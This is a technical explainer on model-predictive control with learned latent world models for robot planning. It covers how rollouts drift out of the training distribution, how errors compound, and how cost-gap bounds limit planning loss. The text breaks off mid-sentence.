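# Out-of-distribution latent states and unreliable cost predictions in model-predictive control with learned models

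## Planning robot actions with a learned latent model

Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by simulation. A controller simulates many short action sequences in a model of the robot and its surroundings, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out only the beginning of it, observes the result, and plans again. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), which describes an open-source platform for testing such controllers, traces the idea to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Back then, engineers mostly wrote the models by hand, as equations or simulators.

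In the newer version, the world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience. Its encoder compresses an observation, typically a camera image, into a latent state, which is a vector or a set of vectors. Its predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The planner works with these latent states and doesn't need to generate future images, so each simulation takes little enough computation to repeat thousands of times per decision.

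This method is vulnerable because the search determines where the model must be accurate. If a promising action sequence leads to latent states unlike the training data, the predicted outcome and the score computed from it can both be wrong, and the robot may carry out a plan that works only in the model's predictions.

### One control step

For example, a robot arm on a table might have a single camera pointed at it and a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup standing at the far edge. One step of control works as follows.

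1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state $z_0$ and the goal photograph into a latent state $z_g$.
2. The planner proposes a batch of action sequences, each $H$ actions long ($H$ is the planning horizon). For a gripper, an action can be seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation, one for how far the fingers open or close.
3. For each sequence, the predictor computes $\hat z_1$ from $z_0$ and the first action, then $\hat z_2$ from $\hat z_1$ and the second action, and so on up to $\hat z_H$. (The hat marks a prediction.) This chain, in which the predictor runs on its own outputs, is a rollout.
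4. The planner gives each rollout a number, the planning cost, and shifts its proposals towards the cheap ones. It goes through the second, third and fourth steps several times.
5. The robot executes the first action or the first few. The camera takes a new image, and everything starts again from there.

The new image matters because prediction errors accumulate along a rollout, and each new image lets the planner start again from a latent state based on a real observation. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit in simulation. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, the system succeeded in 74% of trials when it planned once and executed the whole plan without new images, and in 96% when it replanned. On Push-T, a standard benchmark in which a small pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given pose, replanning raised the success rate from 86% to 90%.

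### What the model learns from

The training data are recordings of a robot doing things. Cut into single steps, they become triplets: an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ that followed, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. In the formulation of Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, training adjusts the predictor's weights $\theta$ to minimise

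$$\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,o_{t+1})\sim \mathcal{T}}\;\big\|\,\mathrm{pred}_\theta(\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\,a_t)-\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\,\big\|_2^2 .$$

The model encodes the first image and predicts the latent state one step ahead. The training loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the encoding of the image that came next, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{T}$. Practitioners call this teacher forcing because the predictor always starts from the encoding of a real observation. During planning, however, it mostly starts from its own previous output, so some teams add a loss term that runs the predictor for two or more steps before comparing. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried up to six steps and got the best results with two for simulated navigation and six for real manipulation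 data.

This loss uses no rewards and no labels for the robot's task or whether it succeeded. The model learns the effects of actions, and the goal is introduced only at planning time.

### Two ways to score a rollout

With a goal photograph, the obvious score is how close the rollout ends to the goal's latent state:

$$C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\|\hat z_H-z_g\|_2^2 .$$

Some systems sum absolute differences (the L1 distance) instead of squared ones. Terver and colleagues compared the two and recommend the squared version.

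Papers in this area often call this number the energy. The term comes from energy-based models, machine-learning methods that assign low numbers to combinations of variables that fit together and high numbers to those that do not. These methods infer unknown variables by searching for the values that give the lowest number. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes latent MPC as an instance of this approach, in which the planner searches for the actions whose predicted end state best fits the goal.

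In the goal-image planners described here, energy is the distance between two points in a space whose scale depends on the encoder. The planners never convert energies into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, as one can in statistical physics. A low energy means that the predicted end state lies near the goal, but it does not indicate how likely the prediction is to be correct.

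*V-JEPA 2* (2025) plots the energy for a start image and a goal image from a real arm, varying a single action over a grid of sideways and forward movements. The correct action was a 10 cm move along one axis, and the energy was lowest at about 5 cm along the same axis. The paper presents this as evidence that the model has learned what actions do. That seems fair for the direction, but the distance is only about half what it should be. The arm still reaches its goal because it replans after every action.

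The other common score needs rewards in the training data. The world model gets two more outputs: a predicted reward $R$ for each step, and a terminal value $Q$, an estimate of all the reward still to come after the last planned step. The planner maximises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(\hat z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H Q(\hat z_H,a_H),$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the encoded current observation and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. (The planning cost is then this sum with its sign flipped.) Without $Q$, a planner with a short horizon would ignore anything that pays off later than $H$ steps ahead. The price is one more learned quantity that can be wrong, and value estimates of this kind are prone to come out too high.

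### Two ways to search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses the model only to score action sequences. It draws a batch of sequences from a Gaussian distribution, rolls each out in the model, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost (the elites), refits the Gaussian's mean and variance to them, and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, the mean of the last Gaussian is the plan. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) draw 300 sequences per round, keep 30, and run up to 30 rounds on Push-T, for up to 9,000 rollouts per plan. They note that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan and gets harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

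Gradient-based planning uses the fact that the predictor is a differentiable function. It starts from a random action sequence, rolls it out, computes the cost, and works backwards through the whole rollout to find how the cost would change with each action. Then it moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost,

$$a_t\leftarrow a_t-\eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t},$$

with a step size $\eta$, and repeats. The weights of the model stay fixed; only the actions change. A recent planner of this type, from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), also projects the finished plan back into the range of actions the robot accepts.

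In practice, gradient descent has often done worse than CEM, even though the gradient shows how to change the actions to lower the predicted cost, while CEM has to sample action sequences and compare them. Zhou and colleagues ran both on the same model without replanning, and on Push-T CEM reached 86% and gradient descent 28%. Terver and colleagues compared four optimisers across several models and also recommend CEM.

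### Four systems

Most of the evidence on this failure comes from a handful of models, and they differ in ways that matter for it.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a very large collection of images, as its encoder. DINOv2 divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues keep this encoder fixed and train only a predictor of about 19 million weights, separately for each environment. When they replaced the patches with a single summary vector per image from the same network, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. Success also depended on the amount of data. A model trained on 200 recorded trajectories solved 8% of Push-T trials, while one trained on 18,500 solved 92%. All six test environments are simulated, and Zhou and colleagues list the need for data with sufficient coverage of states and actions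 as their first limitation.

V-JEPA 2-AC is the system with results on real hardware. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts the encoding of an observation rather than the observation itself; AC means action-conditioned.) Its encoder was trained on a large collection of internet video and then frozen. Its predictor, which has about 300 million weights, was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a Franka arm, a common research robot, by remote control. The *V-JEPA 2* team then tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings. Across both laboratories, the arm reached a target position in every trial and grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. With intermediate goal photographs to guide it, the arm picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials. Each rate comes from ten trials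 per laboratory, so the differences between tasks are rough. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. Training with only a prediction loss fails because the encoder can reduce that loss to zero by giving every image the same latent state, which makes the model useless. This failure is called collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second loss term that pushes the distribution of latent states towards a standard Gaussian. The model is small, with 15 million weights and one vector of 192 numbers per image. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and beats it on Push-T, but does worse on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that recordings with so little variety are hard to spread into a high-dimensional Gaussian.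 The control tests are again all in simulation.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses the reward-and-value score. Besides an encoder and predictor, it has a reward output, a terminal value and a policy, which is a network that proposes an action directly. Five networks estimate the terminal value, and training uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates to reduce bias. The planner is a relative of CEM that takes a weighted average of good action sequences, and some of its candidates come from the policy. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. It was designed to learn from rewards, and when Zhou and colleagues trained it without any, it solved none of their navigation and pushing tasks. Unlike the other three, which learn once from a fixed set of recordings, TD-MPC2 in its standard form alternates between acting and training,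 so the results of its own plans become training data.

### Inside and outside the data

A world model's data support is the region of latent states and actions that its training data cover. A latent state is out-of-distribution if it lies outside this region or in a part that the data barely cover. An out-of-distribution transition is a pair of latent state and action unlike any in the data, even if the predicted next state resembles states in the data.

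The V-JEPA 2-AC recordings of a Franka arm run at four frames per second, and an action is the change in the gripper's pose from one frame to the next. People operating the arm remotely do not usually move it far in a quarter of a second. During planning, the team caps each action at about 13 cm of gripper movement because it considers large actions "relatively out-of-distribution for the models".

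Suppose someone removed the cap and the planner tried a 40 cm jump that would put the gripper right beside the cup. The arm's current pose is ordinary, and the predicted pose may be too, since the recordings contain plenty of grippers next to objects. But no recording shows an arm moving from one pose to the other in a quarter of a second, so this is an out-of-distribution transition. Looking at the predicted state alone would not reveal it. The predictor might also output a latent state that corresponds to no possible image, such as one with traces of the arm in both places. That would be an out-of-distribution latent state, and every later step of the rollout would build on it.

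A learned model can still be accurate outside the support of its training data. The arm controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC worked in two laboratories that did not appear in the model's training recordings. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on gathering a pile of particles, then removed more than half of them. The resulting images were new, but the robot still gathered the remaining particles into the target square, perhaps because each image patch still resembled those in the training data. However, training gives no assurance that the error is small outside the support.

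The training loss cannot give that assurance because it is an average over recorded transitions. A low loss means that errors are small on average across the recorded situations, with common situations counting more. It does not limit the error for a latent state and action that never occur in the recordings. Maes and colleagues point out in *stable-worldmodel* that standard benchmarks tend to test models close to their training distribution, and that success there does not imply dynamics good enough for long-horizon planning. Their own tests of LeWorldModel draw both the start and the goal from the recorded trajectories.

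Even when the start and goal are familiar, the planner can consider action sequences unlike any in the training data. CEM samples its first batch of actions from a Gaussian centred on zero, regardless of which actions were recorded. With the LeWorldModel settings for Push-T, one plan takes up to 9,000 rollouts of five predictions each, or 45,000 predictions, but the real outcome is observed for only one action sequence. Training on the planner's own experience, as TD-MPC2 does, adds the executed actions to the data but not the thousands of rejected candidates. The model learns to predict the next state along recorded trajectories, but the planner uses it to optimise action sequences that are not constrained to stay near those trajectories. Agrawal and colleagues call this mismatch a train-test gap.

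## How planning reaches unfamiliar latent states

A rollout can start outside the data support because the camera image looks unlike the training images. It can leave the support when the planner tries actions that no recording contains. It can also drift out under ordinary actions, because each prediction is slightly wrong and the next one builds on it. On a real robot, these causes occur together.

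### An unfamiliar camera view

A robot arm's actions are numbers in the robot's coordinates, for example 5 cm along the x axis. In the camera image, that movement may go left, right or towards the camera, depending on where the camera is. The model has to infer the direction of the axes from the image, and it learns to do this from the camera positions in its training recordings.

*V-JEPA 2* measured how moving the camera affects V-JEPA 2-AC. For each camera position, it paired the actions the arm made with the actions the model inferred using a one-step rollout. The inferred axes were off by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera position, so the model did not fail suddenly at some boundary.

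Thanks to replanning, the arm still got to within 4 cm of its goal every time, but it wasted part of each movement. A short step at an angle θ from the right direction brings the gripper closer by only cos θ times the step's length, which is 87% at 30 degrees, half at 60 and nothing at 90. This fits the team's observation that the distance to the goal shrank at every step, though by less than it could have. Since the error is mostly a rotation, the team suggests calibrating the model by rotating all its inferred actions back. The correction itself takes little work, but someone first has to notice the problem and collect pairs of actions for the new camera position.

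Terver and colleagues faced a more severe case when they trained their models on recordings of a real Franka arm and tested them in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen with the same type of arm. The models could not roll out action sequences well until the researchers adjusted the simulated camera to roughly match a camera position in the recordings. They give no success rates for the unmatched view, so this is an informal observation.

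The form of the input can also be unfamiliar. In one case, the predictors took a short window of past latent states as input. When this window was longer during planning than in training, the predictions deteriorated rapidly along the rollout.

### Actions that no recording contains

On simulated tasks, Terver and colleagues rescale the recorded actions so that each coordinate has mean zero and standard deviation one, and CEM draws its first batch from a standard Gaussian in the same units. A single sampled action is therefore about as large as a typical recorded one. But CEM draws the actions independently, so in a plan of 25 actions the sideways component changes sign about 12 times, far more often than when someone slides a block towards a target.

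How much this matters depends on the data. For PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze, the recordings are fully random trajectories, which presumably contain plenty of such jitter. The Push-T recordings are replays of expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. They probably cover the area around good solutions well and contain less data further away.

Many of these predictors also take five consecutive actions per call, so a plan of 25 actions needs only five predictions. On Push-T, where an action is two numbers, each call receives ten numbers. Errors accumulate over fewer steps, but the training data have to cover combinations of five actions instead of single actions.

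The search then favours the candidates whose costs the model predicts least accurately. Suppose that 300 candidate plans all have the same true cost. For 290 of them, the predicted cost has a random error with standard deviation 0.1. The other ten are unlike the training data, and their errors have standard deviation 1. If all errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the plan with the lowest predicted cost comes from the unfamiliar ten about 99% of the time. This happens even though the model doesn't systematically underestimate the costs of unfamiliar plans, because their predicted costs vary more and the planner picks the lowest.

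CEM softens this by averaging over its elites. With 30 elites, four or five would come from the unfamiliar ten. But that still means that 3% of the candidates make up about 15% of the elites, and the next batch shifts towards them. (Gradient-based planners can exploit prediction errors more directly, since they follow the slope of the predicted cost.)

Limiting the size of actions removes some of these candidates. Terver and colleagues adopted the cap from V-JEPA 2-AC for their experiments on real-arm data and found that it improved planning. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar actions had made planning worse, because the cap was lower than the typical standard deviation of the recorded actions and so excluded many familiar actions too. The cap also shrank the search space, which makes the search easier regardless of which actions are excluded.

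An unfamiliar transition can lead to a familiar-looking latent state. The predictor is always trained to output encodings of real images, so it may well output something similar even for an impossible action, as when a model lets a simulated car jump out of an obstacle onto free ground.

### Small errors that accumulate

Even with a familiar start and familiar actions, the predictor soon works with inputs that differ from its training inputs. Let $z_k$ be the encoding of the image that the robot would really see after $k$ steps, $\hat z_k$ the predicted latent state, and $e_k=\|\hat z_k-z_k\|$ the distance between them. Write $P$ for the predictor and leave the action out of the notation. Adding and subtracting $P(z_k)$ gives

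$$\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}=\big[P(\hat z_k)-P(z_k)\big]+\big[P(z_k)-z_{k+1}\big].$$

The second bracket is the error that the predictor makes even when it starts from a real observation. Call its largest size $\varepsilon$. The first bracket is the change in the output caused by the wrong input. If the predictor enlarges differences between inputs by at most a factor $a$, this change is at most $a\,e_k$. In the worst case the two add up:

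$$e_{k+1}=a\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad e_0=0.$$

The solution is $e_k=\varepsilon\,(a^k-1)/(a-1)$, or simply $k\varepsilon$ when $a=1$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, it gives these errors:

| Growth factor $a$ | After 5 steps | After 15 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The three predictors' errors look similar after five steps, but after fifteen, the error at $a=1.2$ is almost five times the error at $a=1$. When $a<1$, the error levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-a)$, which is 0.05 here.

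Terver and colleagues derive this recursion as an upper bound and give a one-dimensional example that reaches it exactly. In the example, the true state stays at zero, while the predictor multiplies its input by $a$ and adds $\varepsilon$ at each step. They argue that $a$ is well above one for transformer predictors without special constraints. But $a$ is a worst case over all inputs and directions. The error in a particular rollout can be much smaller than the bound, because errors may partly cancel or point in directions that the predictor shrinks.

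The recursion also treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, although the training loss only keeps it small near the data. Suppose instead that the one-step error grows with the distance $d_k$ between the predictor's input and the data, as $\varepsilon_0+b\,d_k$. If the real trajectory stays within the data, $d_k$ is at most $e_k$, and the worst case becomes

$$e_{k+1}=(a+b)\,e_k+\varepsilon_0.$$

The error moves the input away from the data, and this makes the next error larger. With $a=1$, $b=0.2$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, the error after fifteen steps is 0.72 instead of 0.15. (In the bound from Terver and colleagues, the worst-case $a$ already includes this effect. Splitting it in two shows where the growth comes from.)

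If the plan also takes the robot itself a distance $u$ away from the data, $d_k$ can reach $e_k+u$, and the constant term rises to $\varepsilon_0+b\,u$. With $u=0.1$, the constant term rises from 0.01 to 0.03, which triples the error at every step, to about 2.2 after fifteen steps. An unfamiliar starting image has the same effect, with $u$ above zero from the beginning.

Training the predictor on its own outputs for several steps should help, but Terver and colleagues expect a trade-off. Outputs from deep in a rollout lie far from anything the encoder produces. They conjecture that learning to handle these outputs lowers $a$ around the rollout, but it also takes capacity away from real observations and so raises $\varepsilon$. They suggest that this trade-off explains why two steps worked best in clean simulations and six on noisy real recordings.

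They also found a bug in the code behind V-JEPA 2-AC's published results. The training included a two-step loss, but the bug made the model learn to repeat its own previous prediction instead of predicting the next real latent state. Fixing the bug and retraining gave much better action scores, which measure how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones on real-arm videos. Yet when they decoded the predicted latent states into images, the faulty model's rollouts looked about as good as the corrected model's, so looking at decoded rollouts is evidently a poor test of whether a model can plan.

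### Measuring drift separately from the cost

A plan can fail because the model predicts the wrong end state, or because the planning cost gives a misleading score to a correctly predicted one. *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026) separates these two causes by running candidate plans in the simulator and computing three costs for each. $\hat C$ is the planner's usual distance-to-goal cost, averaged over the coordinates. $C$ is the same cost computed from the encoding of the image that the simulator produced. $J$ is a physical cost, such as the length of the shortest path to the goal around the walls.

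Rollout accuracy means that the model predicts well over several steps when it runs on its own outputs. For planning, what counts is whether $\hat C$ ranks the candidates in the same order as $C$. Planning-cost alignment means that $C$ ranks them in the same order as $J$. If $m$ is the mean squared error of the predicted end state, then

$$|\hat C-C|\le m+2\sqrt{mC}.$$

The same prediction error can therefore change the cost more when the state is far from the goal. With $m=0.01$, it can shift a cost of 0.04 by up to 0.05, and a cost of 1 by up to 0.21. This bound guarantees a small cost error only where $m$ is known to be small, which can't be assumed outside the data support.

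CARE-WM is a new training method for LeWorldModel that keeps the same architecture and planner. The predictor makes a normal pass over encoded observations, then a second pass over its own predictions from the first. The loss compares the predictions from both passes with the real encodings, and the error of the second pass also corrects the first. CARE-WM also automatically adjusts how strongly training pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian.

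To measure the drift, Lin and Zhao ran the predictors on the actions from 64 recorded segments per task, which rules out unfamiliar actions as a cause. The table below gives mean squared errors in thousandths. The first column shows the error on the sixth prediction when the model receives real observations as input, and the others show the error after one, two and five steps in which the model receives its own predictions instead.

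| Task and model | Real input | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 1.35 | 2.61 | 4.45 | 37.28 |
| Push-T, CARE-WM | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 7.18 |
| Two-Room, LeWorldModel | 1.12 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 8.61 |
| Two-Room, CARE-WM | 1.14 | 1.79 | 2.72 | 4.40 |

On Push-T, LeWorldModel's error is 28 times larger after five self-fed steps than with real input. On Two-Room, where a dot moves between two rooms, it is about eight times larger. Contact may explain the difference, since a small error in the pusher's position can determine whether it touches the block. The error rises steeply between two and five steps, likely because the predictor takes three latent states as input and, from the third self-fed step on, none of them comes from a real image.

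Lin and Zhao also split LeWorldModel's error of 37.28 on Push-T into parts. The model's error on real input contributes 1.35, and the change in its prediction when its input is its own earlier predictions contributes 35.97. A small cross term accounts for the difference. In the recursion, almost all of the error comes from $a\,e_k$ rather than $\varepsilon$.

A few rollouts can account for most of the drift, which an average error does not show. In one variant, Lin and Zhao trained the predictor on its own outputs but did not let the second pass correct the first. Between epochs 10 and 50 of a run on Push-T, the average one-step error fell by 42.5%, while the average error at the fifth step rose by 81%. The fifth-step error fell in 21 of the 32 rollouts, but three rollouts accounted for two thirds of the total. All 32 came from training episodes, so a model can leave the support of its training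 data even while replaying that data. In the planning tests, this variant solved only 53% of Push-T trials.

CARE-WM solved 97% of Push-T trials in Lin and Zhao's tests, against 83.7% for LeWorldModel. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because Sun and Zhu (2026) report 96% for LeWorldModel in *MemWM* on the same task, with the same goal distance and 50-action limit.

Rank correlations are a more direct measure, with 1 meaning identical order. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's correlation was 0.89 between $\hat C$ and $C$ and 0.91 between $C$ and $J$, so some of the ordering was lost at both steps. On Two-Room the correlations were 0.93 and 0.87, so the cost itself was the larger source of ranking error there. CARE-WM raised all four correlations to between 0.92 and 0.99.

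These figures are high partly because the test was easy. Lin and Zhao made the 63 candidates for each start by adding noise to a demonstrated action sequence, so the candidates varied around a solution that works. The figures also cover all candidates, while the planner has to choose among the best. Among the four plans with the lowest predicted cost under CARE-WM, a failing plan ranked ahead of a successful one in 37.5% of pairs on Push-T and 51.3% on Two-Room; random ranking would give 50%. These rates are rough because only 106 starts on Push-T and 39 on Two-Room had both successful and failing plans among the four.

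### What replanning repairs

Each new camera image resets $e_k$ to zero. At $a=1.2$, the error stays at or below 0.07 if the robot plans and executes five steps at a time, but reaches 0.72 by the end of a single fifteen-step plan. In the lopsided Push-T run above, giving the predictor real observations at every step cut its fifth-step error by 93%.

A new image does not change the model, though. If the robot has moved into a region that the training data barely cover, the encoder updates the latent state, but the predictor still makes the same kind of mistake. In the recursion, replanning resets $e_k$ but leaves $u$ and $b$ unchanged. Suppose the training data contain no examples of an arm pressed against a cupboard, and the model predicts that the arm will slide through. When the arm pushes and nothing moves, the new image looks like the old one and gives the planner no basis for changing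 its plan.

In the camera experiment with V-JEPA 2-AC, replanning from new images brought the arm close to its goal, even though the axes stayed rotated and each new plan repeated the error. The error was tolerable because every step still made some progress and the arm could correct its course later. Replanning cannot undo an irreversible step, such as knocking a cup off the table.

Planning also depends on what the encoder can distinguish. In simulated reaching tasks, Terver and colleagues saw arms get close to the goal and then oscillate around it, even though the planner kept receiving new images. Near the goal, small movements hardly changed the latent state. Adding the robot's own position readings as an input improved results.

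### Why planners look only a few steps ahead

According to *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026), visual MPC often plans only three to five steps ahead because long rollouts take a lot of computation and their errors compound. Occlusion makes the compounding errors worse because the controller has to rely more on predictions when something blocks the camera's view.

The test tasks often fit these short horizons. Terver and colleagues found Robocasa's pick-and-place tasks too long for their planner, so they defined easier ones that start with the arm and the object closer to the target. For Push-T, they chose starts from which the goal is reachable within the planning horizon. When Sun and Zhu placed the goal up to 50 steps away instead of 25, LeWorldModel's success rate dropped markedly. Their own model, which adds a learned memory to the same design, went from about 90% to 88% on Reacher,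 a task with a simulated two-joint arm. Sun and Zhu attribute the difference to reduced error accumulation. This is plausible, but a distant goal also makes the search harder, so success rates alone are not enough to confirm it.

Since a short horizon leaves later rewards to the terminal value, Du and colleagues keep a longer one and reduce the influence of its distant part. Several value networks, called critics, estimate the future reward at each predicted state, and the planner scores a rollout with

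$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1}+\lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\mu_{t+1}$ the critics' average estimate for the next state. When $\lambda_t$ is close to one, the score depends on the rest of the rollout. When it is close to zero, the critics' estimate replaces the rest. If $\lambda_t$ were 0.5 throughout, everything after the fifth step would count for about 3% of its normal weight.

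The method lowers $\lambda_t$ when the critics disagree, a sign that the state is unfamiliar. It also lowers $\lambda_t$ when their average estimate is high, so a high value estimate alone can shorten the rollout. Du and colleagues report better results than TD-MPC2 on fourteen simulated visual tasks, and they used the controller to spray sand with a real robot whose view was heavily occluded. But relying less on the predicted states means relying more on the critics, which are also learned.

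A model can also avoid feeding its predictions back altogether. Fast-LeWM, a variant of LeWorldModel that Lin and Zhao included in their comparison, predicts the end state directly from the current latent state and the whole action sequence. It did somewhat better than LeWorldModel on Push-T (88% against 83.7%) but worse on Scene, a simulated manipulation task (61.3% against 66.3%). Because it takes the 25 actions of a plan as a single input, its training data have to cover entire action sequences.

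## Why a distance-to-goal cost can be wrong without limit there

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much harm a wrong predicted distance to the goal can do to a robot when a rollout leaves the data support. The theory is about the cost gap, which is a plan's true cost minus its predicted cost. The true cost is the distance between the goal's latent state and the encoding of the image the robot would see at the end of the plan. When the gap is positive, the model is too optimistic. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed, and it uses the distance instead of its square.) The theory does not consider the possibility that latent distance is itself a poor measure of progress.

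### A plan through a wall

Suppose a dot moves around a room and its latent state is its position. The training recordings include moves that start close to a wall, but none in which the dot touches one. In every recorded move, the new position equals the old position plus the action. The model learns this rule exactly, so its error on the training data is zero.

Now a thin wall stands between the dot and the goal, 1.0 short of the goal, and the planner compares two plans. The first plan goes straight ahead. The model predicts that the dot will pass through the wall and end on the goal, but the real dot stops at the wall. The second plan goes around the end of the wall and overshoots the goal. The model predicts that the dot will end 0.3 past the goal, but the back wall of the room stops the real dot 0.2 past it.

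| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Cost gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Detour | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The planner picks the straight plan because its predicted cost is lower. The dot ends up 1.0 from the goal instead of 0.2, a loss of 0.8. Both predictions were wrong, but only the error about the straight plan caused the bad choice. The planner would take the detour if the model got the straight plan right, but would still choose the straight plan into the wall if the model got only the detour right. Replanning wouldn't help either, as with the arm pressed against the cupboard.

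### From the cost gap to the loss

Write $\hat C(u)$ for the predicted cost of a plan $u$ and $C(u)$ for its true cost. Let $\hat u$ be the plan that the planner chooses, $u^\star$ the candidate with the lowest true cost, and $g$ the largest absolute cost gap among all candidates. The central theorem of You and colleagues is

$$C(\hat u)-C(u^\star)\le 2g.$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. No gap is larger than $g$, so $C(\hat u)\le \hat C(\hat u)+g$.
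2. The planner chose $\hat u$ because its predicted cost was the lowest, so $\hat C(\hat u)\le \hat C(u^\star)$.
3. The gap at the best plan is no larger than $g$ either, so $\hat C(u^\star)\le C(u^\star)+g$.

Together, these steps give $C(\hat u)\le C(u^\star)+2g$. In the wall example, $g$ is 1.0, so the bound on the loss is 2.0, and the actual loss is 0.8. The factor of two is necessary. If two plans have true costs of 0.2 and 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5 for both, each gap is 0.3, and a planner that picks the worse plan loses 0.6, which is twice the gap.

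The second step assumes that the search finds the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. If it stops at a plan whose predicted cost is $\eta$ higher, the limit becomes $2g+\eta$.

*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the same doubling argument to squared distances. If a predicted end state is off by $e$, and both it and the real end state lie within $R$ of the goal, the squared distance is off by at most $2Re$. The loss is then at most $4R$ times the largest $e$ among all candidates, plus a term for encoder error. Both versions of the bound depend on the largest error among the candidates, so the guarantee can be useless even for a model that predicts nearly all plans well.

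The planner can still choose well when $g$ is large. If the model added 5 to every predicted cost, $g$ would be 5, but the planner would choose the same plan and lose nothing. You et al. conclude that the sole objective should be for predicted costs to agree with true costs. Such agreement is enough for good planning but isn't necessary, because the planner only has to rank a good plan first.

### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

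Writing $\Delta(u)=C(u)-\hat C(u)$ for the cost gap, one can also state the loss exactly:

$$C(\hat u)-C(u^\star)=\Delta(\hat u)-\Delta(u^\star)-\big[\hat C(u^\star)-\hat C(\hat u)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the predicted advantage of the chosen plan and is never negative. For the wall, the formula gives 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.

For the chosen plan, a prediction error does harm only when the model underestimates the cost. A negative gap for that plan means the outcome is better than predicted. Greatly overestimating the cost of a bad plan has no effect, because the planner would have rejected that plan anyway. You et al. use "hole" for a candidate that has the lowest predicted cost but a high true cost.

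Overestimated costs can also affect the loss, contrary to their claim that only underestimated costs do, because their formula also contains the gap at the best plan. If the best plan has a true cost of 0.2 and a predicted cost of 0.6, and another plan has a true and predicted cost of 0.5, the planner takes the second plan and loses 0.3, even though the predicted cost of that plan was exactly right.

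Still, pessimism is the lesser danger. For any candidate $v$,

$$C(\hat u)\le \hat C(v)+\Delta(\hat u),$$

so if the model is not too optimistic about the chosen plan, a single good candidate with a roughly correct predicted cost is enough to keep the loss small. Pessimism has to affect all the good candidates at once to do much damage, while one optimistic error can be enough.

### What zero training error leaves open

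Within the data support, the training error can bound the model's error during planning. If the planner visits each kind of transition at most 50 times as often as it occurs in the data, the mean squared one-step error during planning is at most 50 times the training error. No such bound exists for transitions that the data do not contain. The rule "position plus action" and the rule "position plus action, unless a wall is in the way" have the same training loss on recordings that never touch a wall. A rule that sends the dot to the far side of the room whenever it hits a wall would also have that loss. A real network is unlikely to learn anything that odd, but its training error can't exclude it.

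A predicted distance is never negative, so a plan's true cost can exceed its predicted cost by at most the true cost itself. In a bounded workspace with a well-behaved encoder, true costs have a maximum, which also limits how optimistic a prediction can be. Measurements on the training data give no such limit. Pessimistic errors have no upper limit, because a predicted state can land arbitrarily far from the goal.

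Even in familiar states, the data may not determine what an untried action does. Wu and colleagues trace this to the fact that recordings show one action per state. Suppose that the person steering the dot always moves it halfway towards zero, so that at position $s$ the action is $a=-s/2$. Then these three rules all predict the recorded next position, $s/2$, perfectly:

| Rule for the next position | Prediction for $s=1$, $a=-0.5$ (recorded) | Prediction for $s=1$, $a=+1$ (never tried) |
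| --- | --- | --- |
| $s+a$ (the true one) | 0.5 | 2 |
| $0.5\,s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2s+3a$ | 0.5 | 5 |

If the goal is at 5, a planner using the third rule predicts a cost of zero for the untried action, but the dot ends up 3 away from the goal. More recordings of the same behaviour would not correct this error. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a locally linear system, the information about an action's effect grows with the number of recordings times the variance of that action at a fixed state, so it stays at zero when that variance is zero.

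They also tested this in simulation by restoring a recorded state and executing two different actions from it. In a test world they built so that an action's effect differs between hidden zones, adding 1,024 such pairs improved planning more than adding 1.2 million steps of ordinary recordings. This suggests that the missing alternatives were a large part of the problem, at least in that world.

### Linear models can be too optimistic as well

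The theorem about $2g$ holds for any model, but it doesn't tell anyone how large $g$ is. To estimate it, You and colleagues assume that the planner uses a linear model,

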